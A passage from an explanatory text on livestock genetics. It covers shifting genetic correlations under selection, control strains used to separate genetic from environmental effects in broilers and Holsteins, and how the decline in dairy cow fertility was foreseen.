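Resource allocation theory predicts that a shortage of feed can turn a correlation negative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two families of cows differ in both appetite and how they use their feed. On unlimited feed, cows in the first family eat 30 units, putting 18 into milk and 12 into body reserves. Cows in the second family eat 20 units and put 10 into each. The first family has more of both, so milk and reserves are positively correlated.

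Now the farmer gives every cow 15 units. The first family still puts 60 percent into milk, so it has 9 units for milk and 6 for reserves. The second family has 7.5 for each. The better milkers have smaller reserves, so the correlation is negative, although no gene has changed. Differences in appetite had made milk and reserves rise together, but when every cow eats the same amount, the families differ only in how they divide it.

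Misztal and Gowane report that in American Holsteins, the measured genetic correlation between dairy form (a score for thinness) and productive life (how long a cow lasts in the herd) changed from positive to negative. When yields were lower, a fat cow was often one that turned feed into fat instead of milk. As yields rose, cows' energy needs grew enough to create a shortage in mid-lactation, even without a cut in their ration, and they needed their body fat to cover it. But the comparison is between periods, not between cows on different rations at the same time, so other changes in farming may have contributed.

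In Australian Holsteins, the genetic correlation between milk yield and survival also reversed, from 0.45 in 1993–94 to −0.15 in 2009–10, according to estimates by Haile-Mariam and Pryce cited by Hidalgo Moreno. Breeders relying on the earlier figure would have expected selection for milk to improve survival. The change may not be entirely genetic. Farmers decide which cows to cull, so "survival" may mean something different when their reasons for culling change.

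### Recent changes in commercial animals

Genomic selection, which ranks young animals by their DNA before they have records or offspring of their own, has shortened generations and made selection more accurate, so it may make correlations change faster. In a commercial pig line, Hidalgo Moreno and colleagues compared records from 2009–11 with those from 2015–18. The genetic correlation between growth and a prolificacy trait went from −0.31 to −0.58. The correlation between growth and one litter survival trait went from −0.27 to −0.45, while the correlation with another hardly changed.

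The pigs' genetic covariances stayed fairly stable. The correlations became more negative mainly because genetic variance shrank, and the heritability of growth fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Based on these estimates and the response formulas, each standard deviation of growth gained through selection would have reduced prolificacy by about 0.15 of a standard deviation at the start and 0.34 at the end. A breeder who kept using the first estimates would have underestimated the loss by more than half.

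These estimates included DNA data. Without the DNA data, the correlation moved from −0.28 to −0.73. Hidalgo Moreno considers estimates without it potentially biased because breeders had used it to choose the parents.

The evidence from broilers is mixed. *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes for Growth and Reproductive Traits* (Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues, 2023) followed one commercial line for 23 years and 39 overlapping generations. Estimated by one method, the genetic correlation between body weight and egg production was −0.24 in 1999–2001, −0.28 in 2009–11 and −0.45 in 2020–22. The direction matches the pig results, but the estimates had wide intervals, and heritability showed no overall decline. The line had more than 2 million weight records but only 45,939 egg records. An abstract from the American Society of Animal Science (ASAS, 2024) reports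 that heritabilities fell in a different broiler population, while genetic correlations showed no major change.

Misztal and Gowane argue that genetic parameters changed slowly before genomic selection and quickly afterwards. The pig results fit that account, but the Australian survival correlation reversed over a period that began long before genomic selection was widespread. In *Interpretive Summary*, Misztal and Lourenco (2024) advise recalculating the parameters every generation and paying special attention to traits that are becoming more antagonistic to production. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, they also list informal industry reports of worse sow survival, more calf deaths and lower disease resistance. Those reports do not establish how common the problems are or whether changing correlations caused them.

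Until recently, following this advice was slow. The pig analysis took several months of computing for a few traits. Misztal and Gowane proposed a shortcut that compares predicted breeding values with the later records of the same animals. *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated populations with up to 100,000 animals per generation. The estimates followed the true values closely, and one run on the larger data set took less than an hour.

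The number of generations over which a measured genetic correlation can be trusted varies by trait. Results from Falconer's mice fitted the theory for four generations. The pig estimates were badly out of date after six or seven years, perhaps five generations, whereas the broiler correlation changed little in its first decade, or about 17 generations. Four generations take about 20 years in a dairy herd with a five-year generation, but little more than two years in that broiler line. In the dairy example, the forecast of 12 extra days open over four generations deserves more confidence than the forecast of 30 extra days over ten.

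## How do we know that selection caused the harms?

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that American Holsteins gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004. Over those forty years, the cows also became slower to conceive. But farmers changed feed, buildings and medicines over the same period. Any of those changes could have damaged fertility, and better medicine could have hidden a genetic decline in health. National trends alone therefore cannot separate the effects of selection from the effects of these other changes.

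Researchers can separate genetic effects from environmental ones by comparing selected animals with a control strain, a population kept without selection. If both groups live in the same barn, eat the same feed and get the same treatment, a lasting difference between them must be mostly genetic.

### Keeping a population still

The best-known control strain of meat chickens dates from 1957, when Ed Merritt, Robb Gowe and Allan Grunder combined three commercial strains and an experimental one at a government farm in Ottawa. A branch of it, the Athens-Canadian strain, went to the University of Georgia, and researchers have used that branch in more than 100 papers to represent the meat chickens of the 1950s.

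The keepers of such a strain mate the birds at random and use as many parents as they can. With few parents, chance alone changes which alleles survive, a process called genetic drift. The amount of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne = 4 × males × females / (males + females), and inbreeding rises by 1/(2Ne) per generation. If a station breeds from 40 cocks and 40 hens a year, inbreeding reaches 26 percent after 48 generations. For a trait with a heritability of 0.40, about that of growth rate in poultry, the strain's average will typically have drifted by almost half a standard deviation in an unpredictable direction. With 160 of each sex, inbreeding reaches 7 percent and the typical drift is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

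Inbreeding also tends to lower the control animals' fertility and survival, so the comparison understates the harm from selection. Natural selection continues at the station too. Birds that breed well in its pens leave more chicks, so the strain gradually adapts to the pens. Keepers can limit this by replacing each cock with one of his sons and each hen with one of her daughters, so that prolific birds leave no more descendants than poor breeders.

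Cattle researchers can also use frozen semen. *What 1960's Holstein genetics look like today* (Achen, 2018) describes a University of Minnesota herd that began in 1964 with semen from 20 bulls. When supplies ran low, the keepers collected semen from the bulls' sons. A national store in Colorado now holds enough 1960s semen to breed the herd for another century.

The 1957 chickens seem to have changed little. In 1959 they weighed 2,383 g at 147 days. About half a century later, researchers at the University of Alberta fitted a growth curve to the same strain and estimated its mature weight at 2,373 g. At 42 days the birds were about 7 percent lighter than in 1959, which is trivial compared with the changes in commercial broilers.

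### The 1957 chickens beside modern broilers

In *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers*, Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues (1994) raised Athens-Canadian birds alongside Arbor Acres, a 1991 commercial broiler. They fed some birds of each strain a typical 1957 diet and others a typical 1991 diet. Each of the eight combinations of strain, diet and sex had four pens.

At 42 days, the 1957 birds on the 1957 diet averaged 508 g, and the 1991 birds on the 1991 diet averaged 2,132 g. By then, 9.1 percent of the modern birds had died, compared with 3.3 percent of the old strain. The old strain's deaths came mostly in the first three weeks, while most of the modern birds' deaths came later, from sudden death ("flip-overs") and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Rauw and colleagues give the death rates as 9.7 and 2.2 percent, perhaps for a different combination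 of sex and diet, so the modern rate was roughly three or four times the old one.

The legs differed far more. In tibial dyschondroplasia, cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone. Havenstein and colleagues found it in 48.6 percent of the modern birds on the 1991 diet and about 1.2 percent of the 1957 birds. (The review gives 47.5 percent for the modern birds.) The lesions were also larger in the modern strain, where 42.4 percent took up more than a quarter of the head of the bone, compared with none in the 1957 strain.

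Havenstein later repeated the comparison with a 2001 broiler, the Ross 308, in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003). The table combines weights from that trial with leg results from the earlier one.

| At 42 days | 1957 birds, 1957 diet | 1957 birds, modern diet | Modern birds, 1957 diet | Modern birds, modern diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (2001 broiler) | 539 g | 578 g | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |
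| Leg defect (1991 broiler) | about 1.2% | about 1.2% | 25.6% | 48.6% |

Havenstein's group concluded from the 1991 trial that genes accounted for 85 to 90 percent of the increase in weight. One can work out such a share from the weights in the table. Modern birds on the modern diet weighed 2,133 g more than old birds on the old diet. Modern genes on the old diet account for 1,587 g of this gap, and the modern diet given to old birds accounts for 39 g. The other 507 g appears only when modern birds eat the modern diet. If it is split equally between genes and feed, the genetic share is 86 percent. The share would be 74 percent if none of the 507 g were attributed to genes and 98 percent if all of it were, so the usual figure depends partly on a convention.

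The joint effect of genes and diet is much more important for the leg defect. On the old diet, the defect was 24 percentage points more common in modern birds than in old birds. The modern diet did not raise the rate in old birds, but it raised the rate in modern birds by another 23 points. The susceptibility is genetic, but feed determined how many susceptible birds developed the defect. A farmer could have roughly halved the rate in modern birds by going back to 1957 feed, but the birds would have been about a sixth lighter at 42 days.

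The 2001 broiler reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while the 1957 birds on their own diet would have needed 101. Mortality was low in both strains and only about twice as high in the modern one, so deaths had not risen in proportion to growth. Perhaps breeders had improved the birds' health in the intervening decade, but the Ross 308 comes from a different breeding programme from the Arbor Acres and may already have been hardier. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a review that cites these trials, warns against concluding that rapid growth inevitably causes the heart and circulation to fail.

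The Alberta researchers added a strain unselected since 1978. They raised 180 chicks from it, 180 from the 1957 strain and 180 from a 2005 Ross 308, all on the same modern diet and from parent flocks of the same age. At 42 days, the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds weighed 586 g, 1,205 g and about 2,780 g, a fairly steady increase of 3 to 3.5 percent a year. Relative to body size, the main breast muscle was no larger in the 1978 birds than in the 1957 birds, but in the 2005 birds it was 79 percent larger in males and 85 percent larger in females. A search for the cause of a breast muscle disease would therefore start with what breeders did after 1978.

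### From a genetic difference to an effect of selection

The chicken trials show that modern broilers have worse legs for genetic reasons, but they do not quite show that selection for growth was responsible. Rauw and colleagues point out that the 1957 and 1991 strains did not come from the same population. The ancestors of the Arbor Acres may have had poor legs before anyone selected them for weight.

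Experiments in which researchers do the selecting themselves help fill this gap. In one experiment that the review cites, 28 percent of the males from a line selected for body weight at six weeks had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3 percent from a line selected for efficient use of feed. Mortality was 7.4 percent in the heavy line and 2.0 percent in the efficient one. Both lines had been selected, so the difference suggests that selection for weight in particular caused the harm.

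The turkeys in the erysipelas outbreak came from another such experiment, in which Nestor and colleagues compared a line selected for weight with a random-bred control. The selected birds died at seven times the rate of the controls, but this was a single natural outbreak, and nobody controlled each bird's exposure. The researchers also infected birds deliberately. *Pasteurella multocida*, the bacterium that causes fowl cholera, killed 72.1 percent of the selected birds and 43.6 percent of the controls. Newcastle disease virus killed 32.5 and 15.8 percent. The selected birds were more vulnerable both times, but their death rate was only about twice that of the controls.

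### Two lines of cows on one farm

The Minnesota dairy experiment is better designed than the commercial chicken comparisons because both of its lines come from the same stock. The researchers started with 66 Holstein females, paired them by sire and divided them between two groups (Hansen, Young and colleagues, 1979, *Health Care Requirements of Dairy Cattle. I. Response to Milk Yield Selection*). They mated one group to the bulls with the highest predicted milk yield and the other to bulls that were average in 1964, and managed all the cows identically.

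Crooker's account in *Unique herd of Holsteins could help increase resistance to mastitis* is slightly different. It says that the cows of higher genetic merit founded the selected line. If so, that line started with an advantage in milk yield, though this matters less now that the gap between the lines is so large. The control cows' yield has stayed at about 6,500 kg per lactation while their herdmates' has kept rising.

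There was only one selected line and one control line, so either could have been unusual by chance. But Ma and colleagues report that the selected line followed the national trends in milk yield and fertility, while the control line changed in neither. Genetic drift in one Minnesota herd is unlikely to have matched the whole American breed for forty years.

Over the first nine years, Hansen and colleagues observed 130 selected and 163 control cows. The selected cows cost $27 a year more in labour and other expenses, but their extra milk more than covered this, and the cost of treating reproductive problems did not differ. A farmer who saw only these accounts would have had good reason to keep selecting for milk. Jones, Hansen and Chester-Jones (1994), in *Response of Health Care to Selection for Milk Yield of Dairy Cattle*, followed 236 selected and 227 control cows born between 1975 and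 1990. Health care for the selected cows now cost $49 more per lactation, mostly because of mastitis, and their costs for reproduction, digestion and ketosis had risen faster than the controls'.

These numbers are small for studying disease. In another experiment, which lasted 23 years, researchers compared 139 selected cows with 172 controls and found no significant differences in difficult calving, retained placenta or udder swelling. If selection had doubled the rate of one of these problems from 5 to 10 percent of cows, the expected difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and a comparison of that size would miss it more than half the time. Small herds can also give extreme results. Among the selection experiments in the review, the difference in days open was 143 in one with ten cows in each group and 11 in one with 1,056 observations.

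Inbreeding is a further concern in a small closed herd. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Signature Analysis of Whole-Genome Sequences to Identify Genome Differences*, sequenced 30 unselected and 54 selected Holsteins and estimated average inbreeding at 0.078 in the unselected cows and 0.049 in the selected ones. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it should have made the unselected cows less fertile, so it cannot explain why they conceive more easily.

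Drift is harder to rule out in the genetic data. Ma and colleagues found that allele frequencies differed by at least 0.10 between unselected and modern cows at about 40 percent of the markers they tested, and attributed this to selection. They chose that threshold because two groups of modern Holsteins rarely differed by more, but that comparison does not account for decades of drift in a small herd. Cai and colleagues list drift as a limitation of their own comparison.

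Some control lines change along with the breed. *Association of plasma microRNA expression with age, genetic background and functional traits* describes a Scottish herd in which researchers choose four or five bulls for each line every year. The selected line gets top bulls and the control line gets bulls of average merit for milk fat and protein. As the average bull changes, so does the control line. Comparing the two lines can therefore show the effect of extra selection, but it will understate how far the whole breed has changed since the 1970s.

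### Old animals in modern barns

A control strain reared today also lives in different conditions from its original ones. The 1957 chickens spilled a lot of feed in the Alberta trial, which made them look less efficient than they were. They also spilled feed in the trials by Havenstein's group, and their results varied between those trials. On 1957 diets, they used 3.00 kg of feed per kilogram of growth in the 1991 comparison and 2.34 kg in the 2001 comparison.

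The setting matters for the dairy cows too. Heins, Pereira and colleagues compared 45 unselected control cows with 64 modern Holsteins in an organic grazing herd. The control cows gave 4,114 kg of milk in their first lactation, compared with 6,563 kg for the modern cows. They also had a higher somatic cell score (3.2 versus 2.5), which usually indicates more udder infection. Yet the University of Minnesota's *Unique herd of U of M Holsteins can help reduce mastitis* (2023) reports that unselected cows resist mastitis caused by *E. coli* better than modern ones. Both results may be right, since the cell score reflects many kinds of infection and American breeders have selected for lower scores since the 1990s. These findings therefore don't show that the unselected cows had healthier udders overall.

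Control strains also reveal a harm only once the selected animals have it, and only if somebody started the control strain early enough. The 1957 strain was 34 years old when the 1991 broiler hatched. But unlike old records, live animals let researchers measure traits that nobody thought to record at the time. In *A comparison of the immune performance of a 1991 commercial broiler*, Qureshi and Havenstein (1994) tested the immune systems of both strains and found that 1957 males on the 1957 diet produced the most antibodies. The strains differed little in their macrophages and natural killer cells, which attack infections without prior exposure to them.

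## Was the decline in dairy cow fertility foreseen?

A cow gives milk only after calving, so dairy farmers want her pregnant again within a few months. Between about 1980 and the early 2000s, Holsteins in most dairy countries became harder to get pregnant. Few harms in livestock breeding are as well documented. Before the decline ended, geneticists had published estimates of the risk, a warning, a forecast of how large the decline would be, and a denial that there was much to worry about.

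### Conflicting evidence before 1980

Early studies comparing milk yield with breeding records, including those by Carman in 1955 and Everett and colleagues in 1966, produced conflicting results. Nebel and McGilliard, cited in a review by Rauw and colleagues, later noted that records from before 1970 show little or no link between high yield and poor fertility. After 1975, as yields rose, researchers reported more often that higher yield went with poorer fertility. A careful breeder looking for the problem in 1965 could therefore have failed to find it.

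Even within a single herd, higher milk yield could be linked to better or worse fertility, depending on which cows were included. Freeman, in *Genetic Differences in Health Problems and Calving Difficulty in Dairy Cattle*, analysed 388 lactations from an experimental herd at Ankeny, Iowa. Across all the lactations, each extra 100 lb (45 kg) of milk was associated with 0.16 fewer days from calving to conception. Among only the cows that conceived, it was associated with 0.15 more days. The results differed because the cows that did not conceive also gave less milk.

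The Ankeny herd was also a selection experiment. Starting in 1968, researchers mated half of its cows to the bulls with the highest genetic merit for milk in the country and the other half to roughly average bulls. Daughters of the top bulls gave 3,429 lb (1,555 kg) more milk per lactation, and Freeman found no evidence that they had more reproductive problems. *Reproductive Performance from Daughters of Single and Multiple Trait Selected Sires* (1981) even reported that daughters of bulls selected solely for milk had calving intervals 14 days shorter than daughters of bulls selected less intensely for it.

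These trials could not rule out harm to fertility. A forecast published in 1983 implies that the extra milk at Ankeny would have delayed conception by 8 to 16 days. The time to conception had a standard deviation of 86 days. Even if all 388 lactations had been split evenly between the two groups, the difference would have had a standard error of almost 9 days, so the experiment would probably have missed a delay of that size.

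### The warning of 1980

However, genetic estimates had begun to link higher milk yield with lower fertility. In 1979, the Israeli study *Genetic and phenotypic relationship between reproduction and milk* put the genetic correlation between days open (the time from calving to conception) and daily milk yield at 0.62 to 0.72. It used fertility records from before the lactation in which the milk was measured. This was a sensible precaution, because a cow that takes longer to conceive also milks for longer, so delayed conception can itself affect yield.

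The clearest warning came in 1980 in Philipsson's *Genetic Aspects of Fertility in Cattle*. Several recent investigations seemed to show an antagonism between production and fertility, but Philipsson called the findings "somewhat ambiguous". Philipsson still warned in the abstract that if the correlation is unfavourable, even weakly, long and intense selection for yield will damage fertility unless breeders also select bulls for their daughters' fertility.

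Philipsson also dealt with the usual reason for leaving fertility out, its low heritability. That reason was weak because a trait with low heritability can still have a lot of genetic variation. In American Holsteins, days from calving to the last insemination have a heritability of only 0.04, but a standard deviation of 75 days. One genetic standard deviation is the square root of 0.04 times 75, or 15 days, which is large enough to be well worth selecting for.

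Animals with good genes for fertility are hard to identify, because a cow's own record captures about 4 percent of the variation in breeding value. Averaging the records of a bull's daughters is much more informative. With one record per daughter, the reliability of a bull's evaluation is n / (n + (4 − h²)/h²), where n is the number of daughters and h² is the heritability. With 100 daughters, it is about 50 percent. Philipsson therefore thought that culling infertile cows within herds had almost no genetic effect, while testing bulls on their daughters' fertility gave breeders a basis for selection.

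Rauw and colleagues collected the estimates that soon followed. Berger's group in 1981 found a genetic correlation of 0.62 between first-lactation yield and days open, and Hansen's group in 1983 found 0.37. Three other estimates from the 1980s lie between 0.54 and 0.68. In later lactations, Berger's estimates dropped to 0.15 and 0.18, while Hansen's stayed near 0.4. For the example herd, the correlated-response formula gives 4.6 extra days open per generation with a correlation of 0.62, and 2.7 with 0.37. The size of the correlation was uncertain, as is usual for traits with low heritability, but every estimate was positive.

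*Heritabilities and Correlations of Lactation Yields and Fertility for Holsteins* (1983) estimated from the correlation that a genetic increase of 1,000 kg of milk would add 5 to 10 days open.

By 1986 Freeman, who had found nothing wrong at Ankeny, was worried too, and predicted that if breeders kept raising yields, fertility might fall until they had to select for it as well. Freeman also asked whether physiologists would instead develop techniques that made such selection unnecessary. VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, quote both remarks. They add that new techniques did arrive, including hormone treatments that bring cows into heat on schedule, but that fertility kept falling.

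### The decline in numbers

Oltenacu (2007), in *Health and Welfare in Genetically High Producing Dairy Cows*, brought together the main series.

| Measure | Where | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calving interval | 143 US herds | under 13.0 months (1980) | over 14.5 months (2000) |
| Inseminations per conception | the same herds | 2.0 (1980) | over 3.5 (2000) |
| Pregnancy rate to first service | UK | 56% (1975–82) | about 40% (1995–98) |
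| Cows still alive at 48 months | Northeast US | 80% (1957) | 60% (2002) |

In the United States, the pregnancy rate to first service fell by about half a percentage point a year from 1975 to 1997. The rise to more than 3.5 inseminations comes from 143 herds, whereas VanRaden and colleagues found an average of only 2.1 in 2.2 million Holstein lactations from 1998 to 2000. Some of the gap is expected, because their figure counts inseminations per lactation, whether or not the cow conceived, but the 143 herds may also have done worse than the country as a whole.

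In the northeastern states, milk yield rose steadily from about 5,000 kg in 1957 to 11,000 kg in 2002, but the average calving interval lengthened by only half a month between 1960 and the late 1980s, and then by almost two months in the next 15 years. Oltenacu points out that the change in calving interval follows the pace of genetic gain. Until the mid-1980s, better feeding and management produced most of the extra milk, and after that genetics became the major factor.

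Europe imported much of its fertility problem through American bulls. Norman and Powell report in *Dairy cows of high genetic merit for yields of milk* that American bulls had sired 3 percent of the British artificial insemination bulls born in 1980 and 85 percent of those born in 1990. British cows in the late 1990s were largely a different genetic population from those of the late 1970s.

### Norman and Powell's "misconception"

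Norman and Powell worked at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory that calculates the country's genetic evaluations of dairy cattle. Some breeders feared that intense selection for milk would make cows deteriorate in the other traits that keep them in a herd. In a 1998 paper, when the decline was close to its steepest, Norman and Powell called this a "misconception", because research almost always showed that the groups with the highest first-lactation yields also had the longest average herd life.

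The argument was reasonable because farmers keep a cow only while she conceives, stays healthy and is profitable, so the length of her herd life reflects every aspect of fitness, including those that nobody records. If high yield were harming cows, high yielders should leave the herd early, but four studies published between 1964 and 1995 had found the opposite. Those studies compared individual cows, whose records reflect feed and luck as well as genes. Norman and Powell also had a genetic comparison from a large trial in Poland, in which researchers inseminated Polish Friesian cows with semen from ten countries and kept the daughters together on state farms. The strains ranked in nearly the same order for herd life and lifetime yield as for first-lactation yield.

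Herd life is an imperfect measure of fertility because the farmer decides when a cow leaves the herd. Suppose two cows are still not pregnant 200 days after calving, one giving 35 kg of milk a day and the other 15 kg. The farmer sends the second to slaughter and inseminates the first again. The higher-yielding cow then has a longer herd life, although she is no more fertile. Rauw and colleagues cite several studies in which high-yielding cows got more chances at insemination or were less likely to be culled.

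In *Associations between genetic merit for milk production and animal parameters*, Mackey, Gordon and colleagues followed 19 herds in Northern Ireland for three years from 1998. Cows with higher genetic merit for milk had longer calving intervals, but they were also more likely to calve again and less likely to leave the herd. Herd life therefore depends on farmers' willingness to keep cows that are slow to get back in calf, as well as on the soundness of the cows.

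Many countries allow for this by publishing "functional" longevity, which is herd life adjusted for yield. Powell and VanRaden found that longevity's correlation with yield differed between countries that reported functional longevity and those that reported unadjusted longevity (*Correlation of Longevity Evaluation with Other Trait Evaluations from 14 Countries*).

The argument also inferred change over time from a comparison between cows. High yielders can outlast their herdmates every year even while survival declines across the breed. As American yields doubled, the share of cows alive at four years of age fell by a quarter, when it should have risen if higher yield lengthened life.

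Finally, the association between milk yield and productive life (time in the herd) was weakening. VanRaden and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation at 0.03 in Holsteins born from 1992 to 1994, much lower than in the past, and USDA accordingly reduced the influence of yield in its predictions of productive life. The estimate undermined Norman and Powell's argument. They had made it when these cows were already in milk, and three of their four studies dated from the 1960s.

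They conceded that some reports showed a slight deterioration in reproductive efficiency and resistance to mastitis. They were also right that herd life is a useful trait to select for. The United States began evaluating bulls on productive life in 1994, and poor fertility turned out to be the largest reason for a short productive life, with a genetic correlation of −0.59 between productive life and days open. The genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped in bulls born after 1994, perhaps because of selection for productive life. Norman co-wrote the 2004 paper that reported these findings and introduced the American fertility evaluation.

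### Running on body fat

The main biological explanation is an energy shortage after calving. Milk yield climbs faster than appetite, so for the first third of lactation a high-yielding cow may use more energy than she eats, a state called negative energy balance. The deficit is usually largest in the first two weeks, and the cow covers it from her body reserves.

The ovary needs frequent pulses of luteinising hormone from the pituitary gland to ripen and release an egg, and negative energy balance seems to make those pulses less frequent. In one study that Rauw and colleagues cite, cows first ovulated about 10 days after their energy balance reached its lowest point. A cow that first ovulates late has fewer heat cycles before her first insemination and is then less likely to conceive.

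A cow may also fail to show that she is in heat. In a comparison of ten selected and ten unselected Holsteins, the two groups ovulated at almost the same time, 31 and 29 days after calving, but the selected cows first showed heat at 66 days and the unselected cows at 43. Twenty cows is a very small sample, but *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows* (Butler, 2013) also lists faulty heat behaviour among the defects associated with poor genetic merit for fertility, along with infections of the womb and low levels of progesterone, the hormone that maintains pregnancy. Recessive genes that kill embryos also lower fertility.

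Selection for milk widens the energy gap because appetite only partly keeps up with yield. Oltenacu reports genetic correlations of 0.46 to 0.65 between yield and feed intake, and little evidence that cows of high genetic merit digest or use their feed more efficiently. We would expect this from resource allocation theory, and it would explain why the older records show so little sign of harm. A cow giving 3,000 kg of milk a year could eat enough to support both that yield and her next pregnancy.

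If that is right, the genetic correlation should worsen as yields rise. Pryce, Woolaston and colleagues, in *World Trends in Dairy Cow Fertility*, compared published estimates and found that the correlation increased by about 0.1 for every extra 1,000 litres of milk. They warn that this may be partly an artefact. Low-yielding herds often graze seasonally and need every cow to calve in spring, so their farmers are strict about fertility, while farmers with high-yielding herds tolerate long intervals between calvings. The American figures don't show a continued rise. VanRaden and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.38 for cows born in the early 1990s, close to Hansen's 0.37, although yields were much higher than in Hansen's data.

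### How much of it was management?

Genes explain only part of the decline. VanRaden and colleagues compared the genetic trend in days open, the time from calving to conception, with the actual trend in American Holsteins over four decades and attributed about 40 percent of the change to genetics. Pryce and colleagues put the share in Ireland at 64 percent.

The 1983 forecast leads to a similar conclusion. Norman and Powell estimated American genetic progress at 120 kg of milk a year, or 1,800 kg over 15 years. According to the forecast, that should have added 9 to 18 days open, but the calving interval in the northeastern states grew by almost 60 days. The forecast itself seems to have been sound. In the Northern Irish herds, each additional 100 kg of genetic merit for milk was associated with 1.8 more days between calvings. Mackey and colleagues measured merit as what a cow passes on, which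 is half her breeding value, so this equals 9 days per 1,000 kg of breeding value, within the forecast range of 5 to 10 days.

The differences between farms were far larger. Average calving intervals in the 19 herds ranged from 372 to 447 days, and the share of cows that calved to their first insemination ranged from 17 to 61 percent. Feeding, skill at spotting heat and insemination technique all affect these figures. Mackey and colleagues concluded that a cow's actual yield affected her fertility more than her genetic merit did, and suspected that infertile cows were often not fed to meet their needs.

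In the Minnesota selection experiment, both lines lived in the same barns but only the selected line lost fertility, which suggests a larger role for genes. But a university herd may not have undergone the changes that harmed fertility on commercial farms.

The two causes also interact. According to Oltenacu, the antagonism between yield and conception is stronger in poor environments, so the same genes reduce fertility more on a badly run farm. The 40 percent is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much of the decline breeders could have prevented by selecting differently.

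### When breeders began to select for fertility

The Nordic countries began recording fertility and health in about the early 1980s and soon included both in their breeding goals. Oltenacu credits this with halving the fertility decline in Swedish Holsteins, compared with Holsteins elsewhere, and preventing it in the Swedish Red breed, which had taken in much less foreign stock.

Most other countries gave fertility little serious attention until the mid-1990s. By 2003, at least 13 countries were evaluating bulls for it, but in Britain Wall was still reporting preliminary work on a national fertility index that year. The United States released its first fertility evaluations in February 2003 and added fertility to Net Merit, its national selection index, that August. The evaluations used records of more than 40 million calvings since 1960, so American breeders had been collecting the necessary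 data for decades. They had not routinely evaluated it because the heritability of fertility was so low.

The new American trait was daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day heat cycle. VanRaden and colleagues calculate it from days open:

pregnancy rate = 0.25 × (233 − days open)

A group of daughters that averages 133 days open has a rate of 25 percent, and each extra percentage point is worth four days.

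Pryce and colleagues surveyed Holstein organisations in 16 countries and estimated when genetic merit for fertility stopped falling. The table gives yearly changes, in genetic standard deviations, with the recovery measured over the last five years of data.

| Country | Change per year, cows born 1990–2000 | Turning point (year of birth) | Change per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −0.17 | 2003 | +0.13 |
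| United States | −0.10 | 2003 | +0.11 |
| Australia | −0.08 | 2005 | +0.01 |
| New Zealand | −0.05 | 2001 | +0.02 |
| Finland | −0.04 | 2007 | +0.01 |

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK had no clear turning point yet, though for three of them the data ended with cows born in 2009. Across all the countries, the average calving interval lengthened by 1.25 days a year in the 1990s and levelled off at about 405 days around 2006.

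The recovery in America began too early for the fertility evaluation to have started it. Most of the cows born in 2003 were conceived before the first results came out. Pryce and colleagues suggest that the recovery may have started because of selection for longevity, stricter culling, or a few popular bulls that happened to have fertile daughters. Direct selection for fertility probably then kept it going, since American Holsteins gained fertility at least as fast as they had lost it.

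A geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which now runs the American evaluations, reports in Ag Proud that inseminations per conception in recorded Holstein herds fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020, while milk yield continued to rise. Like the earlier decline in fertility, this improvement was not purely genetic. Better breeding routines, rations and housing also contributed.

The recovery required giving up some selection for milk. Pryce and colleagues calculated that if the genetic correlation between milk and poor fertility is 0.5, at least a third of the weight in a two-trait breeding goal must go to fertility just to stop it falling. If the correlation is 0.3, fertility needs at least 23 percent. Net Merit later gave its three direct measures of cow and heifer fertility a combined weight of less than 7 percent, but it also selects for longevity, which improves fertility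 indirectly.

### The verdict

The decline in dairy cow fertility was foreseen. Philipsson's 1980 abstract, in a journal that any breeding organisation could read, specified the animal, the trait, the direction of change and the condition under which the harm would occur. First-service pregnancy rates had been falling since about 1975, so the timing is less clear-cut. But most of the lengthening of calving intervals in the northeastern United States came after the late 1980s, by which time the forecast of 5 to 10 days per 1,000 kg had also been published.

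Nobody seems to have predicted such a large decline, and much of the decline beyond what was predicted was probably not genetic. In the 1990s, though, the American industry knew fertility was falling and accepted it. Breeders had the warnings, the estimates and the calving records, and they could see their cows taking longer to conceive. They kept selecting for milk and did not select directly for fertility until 2003.

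## Why did dairy judges reward thin, angular cows?

Dairy breeders selected on looks as well as on milk records. For most of the twentieth century, judges preferred cows with prominent bones, widely spaced ribs and little visible fat. Geneticists later found that cows of this shape fall ill more often and take longer to conceive than rounder cows that give the same amount of milk. So part of the fertility decline may come from a trait that breeders selected on purpose.

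### How a cow gets a score for her shape

Conformation, or "type", is an animal's shape and build. Breed associations send classifiers to farms to grade cows' conformation. Holstein Association USA's *Classification* describes a service in which staff score 17 traits in five groups, and owners use the results to plan matings and market their animals. The classifier also gives each cow a final score for overall merit, which goes into her pedigree and affects what her calves sell for. The scores of a bull's daughters help sell his semen. The association also combines conformation with production in its selection index, the TPI.

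Angularity is the lean, open-ribbed look that American classifiers call dairy form, or by an older name, dairy character. The scale in Holstein Association USA's *Linear Descriptive Traits* describes rib spacing, from "extremely tight" to "extremely open". But Dechow (2003), in *Body Condition Score and Dairy Form as Indicators of Dairy Cattle Disease*, thought it likely that many classifiers judge how thin the whole cow looks.

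Body condition score is a separate grade for a cow's fat reserves, usually from 1 (thin) to 5 (fat). *Body Condition Scores and Dairy Form Evaluations as Indicators of Days Open* (Dechow, Rogers and colleagues, 2004) reports a genetic correlation of −0.73 between dairy form and body condition, so breeding for angular cows largely means breeding for thin ones.

### A fair guess about milk

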